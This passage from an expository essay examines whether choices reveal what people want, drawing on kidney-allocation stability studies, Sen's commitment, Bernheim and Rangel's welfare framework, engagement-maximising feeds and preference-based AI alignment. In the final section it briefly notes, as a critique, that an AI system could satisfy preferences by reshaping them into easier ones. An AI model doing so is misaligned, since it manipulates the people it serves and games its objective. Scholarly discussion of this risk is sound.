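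A forecast can come true even if the reward function behind it is wrong, as with the forecast of how the bus manager would respond to a fixed increase in the price of engines. The most useful changes to test are those for which rival reward functions predict different behaviour, such as the landslide on the road to the cottage.

### Asking the same question twice

These tests mostly assume that a person has one utility function to recover. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is true of choices between kidney patients. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers ran the study twice, analysing answers from 19 people the first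 time and 52 the second.

People nearly always gave the same answer when one patient had a clear advantage. Three of the six pairs divided opinion, and on these pairs people departed from their own more common answer 12 to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. These rates slightly understate how much people vary, because whichever answer a person gave more often is treated as their usual one. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations of a pair would appear consistent about 59% of the time, rather than 50%.

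Close calls seem to explain more of the switching than haste does. People switched more often when the two patients' fitted scores were closer together. On the pairs that divided opinion, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. They could also go back after each choice, but did so less than 2% of the time.

The logit rule predicts this pattern. If two options' scores differ by 1.8, a person should choose the higher-scoring one 86% of the time, and if they differ by 4.6, 99% of the time. A random utility model can therefore account for changing answers as long as the person's weights stay the same.

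To see whether the weights changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate models to each person's sessions and compared their predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two logistic regressions agreed:

| Models compared | 19 people | 52 people |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
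| Different people, all sessions combined | 79.9% | 77.7% |

The simulated people show how much disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices. They always followed the same rule, yet the models fitted to their sessions disagreed about a tenth of the time. The models of real people disagreed roughly 6 percentage points more often. This might mean that real people's weights changed, but it might also mean that they wavered on close calls, which the simulated people never did. A fairer comparison would use simulated people with fixed weights and random noise in their choices.

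Agreement between models of different people was only about 5 points lower than agreement between two models of the same person. This gap probably understates how much people differ, because each model in the comparison between people used all of that person's sessions and so contained less error than the models in the same-person comparison.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with eight features per patient. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who had completed at least three valid sessions. People changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient was better in some respects and worse in others. Agreement between the models of a person's sessions also fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. This is some evidence of real change, because pure noise wouldn't depend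 on the time between sessions.

Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. For the unstable group, networks trained on one session became less accurate over later questions in three of four comparisons. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's choices, and it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

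Low accuracy can result from a person's inconsistent answers as well as from a fault in the model. Repeating questions helps to separate the two. If someone gives her usual answer 85% of the time, no model that uses only the patients' features can predict her answers to those questions with more than 85% accuracy.

Repeating the sessions doesn't show which answers to trust. Many people with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have become tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the early sessions are a better guide, or may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later ones are. The choices could look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

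Stable choices needn't reflect much thought either. The traveller who looks only at the fare, out of an old habit, would be perfectly consistent.

### Asking people about their own choices

Keswani and colleagues asked people who finished all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced their decisions, rank the features and describe their strategy. The researchers compared these answers with the importance of each feature in logistic models of each participant's choices.

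Surprisingly, the gap between ratings and models was largest among people with stable answers. Their choices depended on few features, but they reported that more features had mattered. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, since the difference was only borderline significant for the ratings and there was no clear difference in the rankings or written descriptions.

A gap between the model and a person's own account of what matters doesn't prove that the person is wrong. Suppose someone choosing between patients looks first at how many dependents each has, and considers drinking only to break ties. She can truthfully report that both matter. If ties are rare in the survey, drinking will hardly affect her choices, and the model will give it little importance. The analyst could test her account by showing her more pairs of patients with the same number of dependents.

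Explaining a choice can also change a person's mind. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports on interviews about choosing between kidney patients. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant as they reasoned about it. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Four other participants wanted more information about the patients. If people fill in such gaps differently on different days, their answers can change even though their weights do not.

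In the WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) set out to help an American charity decide which organisations should receive donated food. People involved in the donations, including staff and volunteers, compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers trained a model on each person's answers. Participants also wrote explicit scoring rules, which served as a second model, and then chose the model that better represented their views. Most chose the one trained on their comparisons. This is evidence that the trained model was closer to their views than the rules they had written, but both could still have been poor.

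Self-reports can be unreliable too. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers. When the researchers discussed the answers with them, 69% of the participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just reported. A person's approval of a list of inferred weights is therefore only weak evidence that the weights match her own.

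A better test would show the decision-maker her own model mixed with models of other people, without labels. If she approves of the others just as readily, her approval of her own is little evidence that it is accurate. The analyst should also show her some of the decisions each model predicts, because a weight of 0.3 on dependents is hard to judge by itself.

If the decision-maker corrects a weight, the analyst can give her new choices for which the original and corrected models make different predictions. If her choices fit the corrected model, the original was probably wrong about how she decides. If they keep fitting the original, she may be mistaken about how she decides, or her correction may describe how she would like to decide.

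## Whether people's choices show what they want

A model can describe a person's choices exactly and still be a poor guide to what she wants. For example, a traveller may choose trains only by fare and wish she didn't. Economists and philosophers have argued about such cases since Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice.

### The case for deferring to choices

One advantage of choices is that anyone can observe them. Two economists who disagree about how much the traveller enjoys a fast train can still agree about which ticket she bought. Also, when she pays 3 euros extra, she gives up whatever else the money would have bought, whereas she gives up nothing by telling a survey that she would pay, and people tend to overstate what they would pay for consumer goods. Finally, she knows more about her own life than a planner does. A planner who overrules her because he thinks she ought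 to care more about time substitutes his values for hers.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend a strict version of this position. In standard economics, they argue, "welfare" is a name for what a person would choose and implies nothing about her happiness. A finding that a policy raises her welfare means only that she would choose it if she could. Economists can use such findings to explain why some institutions last, and they don't have to act as therapists. In their view, a psychological theory adds to economics only if it predicts new choices, which economists can then test against the choices people make.

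Under this definition, a person's choices always show her welfare. But then the finding that a policy raises her welfare is a reason to adopt it only if we also think people should get what they would choose. Critics mostly dispute this second claim.

### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen made the best-known objections in two essays, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists use a single ranking to describe what a person does, what is in her interest and what she thinks should happen, although these can differ.

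In an example from the second essay, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy calls this unfair. Asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy then asks why he is complaining, since the small one is what he got.

If the first boy would have taken the small apple because the other's pleasure pleases him, a motive Sen calls sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it out of politeness. Sen calls this commitment, which means knowingly choosing an option that is worse for oneself than another available one. An observer who saw only the choice of the small apple would wrongly conclude that it was better for the boy.

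Social rules can also mislead an observer about what people want. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Sen pointed out in 1973 that prisoners who follow a rule against confessing behave as if they cared about each other's sentences, though they may care only about their own.

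An inferred trade-off can be wrong if the model leaves out one of the person's reasons. Suppose a traveller hates long journeys but avoids the fast train, which saves 20 minutes and costs 3 euros more, because its operator mistreats its staff. If the model includes only time and fare, the estimated value of 20 minutes to her will be less than 3 euros. The model may predict her choices on this line well, but a planner who used that estimate would underestimate how much delays bother her.

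An economist could add a term for the operator's conduct, and the model would then describe the traveller's aims correctly. The total utility it assigns still wouldn't measure how well off she is, because part of it represents what she gives up for others. Sen suggested that people rank the preference rankings they might act on. The traveller could rank the one she follows below another that values time, but her choices of trains wouldn't reveal this.

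### Counting only some of the choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel try to keep choice as the measure of welfare even when people choose inconsistently. In their framework, option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. Where her choices conflict, the framework leaves A and B unranked.

Suppose the traveller's app sometimes lists trains by fare and sometimes by journey time. When it lists them by fare, she pays up to 3 euros to save 20 minutes, and when it lists them by time, she pays up to 5. If the fast train costs 2 euros extra, she takes it under either display, so it is better for her. If it costs 6 euros extra, the slow train is better. At 4 euros her choice depends on the display, and the framework doesn't rank the two trains. Her time is therefore worth between 9 and 15 euros an hour. A planner could approve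 a project that saves time at a cost of 8 euros an hour and reject one at 16, but would need some other reason to decide about one at 12.

This ranking can't be circular. Suppose it put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Then she would never choose B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available, so she couldn't choose anything from all three. Since she has to choose something, the three rankings can't all be right. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion ranks more options without ever overruling a choice.

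The rule is demanding because a single contrary choice removes a ranking. Someone who follows the logit rule takes each train at least occasionally, so the framework, taken literally, would never rank the trains. To get more rankings, an analyst has to explain away some of her choices or exclude the conditions in which she made them.

Some choices can be excluded without controversy. An American in London who looks left and steps in front of a car from the right didn't want to be hit. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim asks how to judge welfare when people choose inconsistently for reasons nobody fully understands. He proposes, roughly, disregarding a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. The traveller's habit of choosing by fare still counts under that test, because she knows the times and the fares. Someone who thinks her considered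 wish should prevail would exclude the habit. Her choices can't settle whether to exclude it, for much the same reason that they can't separate bias from preference without a normative assumption.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that removing errors from people's choices would leave a consistent set of preferences. Someone may take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Neither choice need involve a mistake in reasoning, so the person may have no true preference between them. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choices rather than hidden preferences, so they avoid this objection as long as they exclude no choices. Once an analyst excludes some, the objection applies again, as does the worry about planners who impose their own values. The person could decide for herself which display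 should count, but she would make that decision under particular conditions too.

### A user with two systems

Online platforms rely on revealed preference on a huge scale. They record what people watch, infer that people want it, and show them more of the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest finished it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. To isolate the effect of inferring wants from behavior, the paper assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy.

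In their model, a user watches one video after another. Her impulsive side, system 1, reacts to each video as she sees it. If the video hooks system 1, she goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, her forward-looking side, system 2, decides whether to stay. The result depends on four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of a video to system 2 while she still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
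- *q* is the probability, after each video, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a video hooks system 1, which the paper calls moreishness.

A visit begins with videos she wants. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each has a net value of v − W. Once she has had enough, she stays for as long as system 1 remains hooked, which adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. These give her nothing and each costs her W. So

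$$\text{net utility} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad \text{videos watched} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

System 2 foresees all this, and she stays away altogether if a visit would have negative net utility. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Net utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
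| Moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Two of these feeds keep her for ten videos. One gives her twice the utility of the original feed and the other gives her none, but a platform that measures only the length of her visits can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises engagement always leaves her with a net utility of zero. If the platform makes the feed slightly more moreish than that, a heavy user suddenly quits.

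Moreish videos can also be better. Suppose the value of a video is 2 + p, so that it rises with moreishness. Her net utility then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, at a little over six videos a visit, and then falls. Engagement keeps rising until she watches 14.5 videos and her net utility is back to zero. Up to the peak, the platform is right to treat longer visits as a good sign.

Engagement can be a misleading guide to people's welfare even if they have no impulsive system. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have taught them the same thing. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement is a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

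They suggest that a platform can check whether this is true of it by surveying users after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The platform can also count its users, since longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

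The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. This is reasonable for someone who regrets her evening, but it may be wrong, because people also want to relax and a planning self can be too strict.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

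Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Engagement therefore seems to have been a tolerable guide to what people wanted from most tweets but a poor guide to what they wanted from political ones. The two-system model allows for this kind of variation.

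The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A feed can therefore give people what they say they want without improving public debate. The simulation may understate what such a feed could do, because the algorithm had selected about half of the available tweets for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in the ratings in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the user's own side.

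Later experiments tested live feeds, including one on the social network Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 American election (Northwestern University, 2026). Feeds ranked by engagement increased political content and moral outrage. Chronological feeds and feeds designed to limit extreme content showed people less contentious material, and users still had a positive experience.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. This complicates using surveys to measure what people want, because a feed that changes opinions may also change which posts people say they want.

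Some of the gap between what people say they want and what they choose may come from the options available to them. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built a news app that let readers change how complex or opinionated an article was without changing the event it covered. What people read then moved closer to their stated preferences, and they were more satisfied. Most wanted less opinion and more facts. Someone who had seen only their earlier reading might have concluded that they liked opinionated news.

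How people are asked also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. When they specified their wishes through a structured manual process instead, the figures were 33% and 28%, too close to show a clear preference. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 young Americans put together a news feed for an imaginary person and found their own feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. But the researchers deliberately excluded people whose behaviour already matched what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common the gap between the two is.

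Even a well-designed feed can stop matching what people want if they have to maintain it themselves. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. Everyone could state what they wanted to see more or less of. For one group, the extension also asked about preferences during browsing and adjusted the feed automatically. The other group had to start each adjustment by hand, and did so less than twice per person on average. Videos people wanted made up 49.3% of the first group's feed and 20.3% of the second's.

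The first group also spent 58.7% of its viewing time on wanted videos, more than those videos' share of the feed. So these people watched what they said they wanted when the feed showed it to them. The study was small, and it compared two versions of a tool for stating preferences, so it doesn't show how either compares with YouTube's ordinary feed.

### Preferences as a target for AI

Developers who train a chatbot on raters' comparisons also use choices as a guide to what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

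Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is a mistake to treat preferences as a full account of what people want. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, but a preference only records which option they ranked higher. Without the reasons, an AI system can't tell how someone would want it to act in a new situation.

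They also argue that some values have no fixed rate of exchange. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these options without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding 100 euros to either option would make her choose it, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it has to give the two options either equal numbers, which means she is indifferent, or different numbers, which means she prefers one.

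Preferences also change, sometimes because people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. An AI system that aims to satisfy preferences could succeed by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems be aligned with standards for their roles, such as the role of assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. They note that raters already judge whether answers are helpful or harmless rather than reporting what they personally want.

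Despite their critique, they accept that a single reward function can be appropriate for narrow choices such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort. The traveller's 12 euros an hour comes from a choice of this kind, so it would be a poor guide to whether she should take a job far from her family.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the word already covers Sen's commitments. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), uses it for everything a person cares about, including other people and the distant future. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that utility functions this general are very hard to learn, because a function that rewards only the exact sequence of observed choices always fits.

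Another reply is to aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought more. This would help the traveller if she had never compared the journey times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard it as a partial solution, because people's values can change without them becoming better informed, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better to aim for.

Decision theorists also object to leaving options unranked. Someone who can't rank A and B might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, and end up with something worse than she started with. She can avoid this by planning ahead or by remembering what she gave up, so the argument doesn't prove that every rational person must rank all her options.

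The hardest question for the alternative is where its standards come from. People have to judge what a good assistant does, and their judgements can be as inconsistent and easily influenced as their other choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly describes preferences as layered and partly formed through interaction with AI, so that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Negotiation would let the people affected decide, rather than an analyst, but they would still have to agree on when to follow what someone chooses and when to follow what she says she wants.
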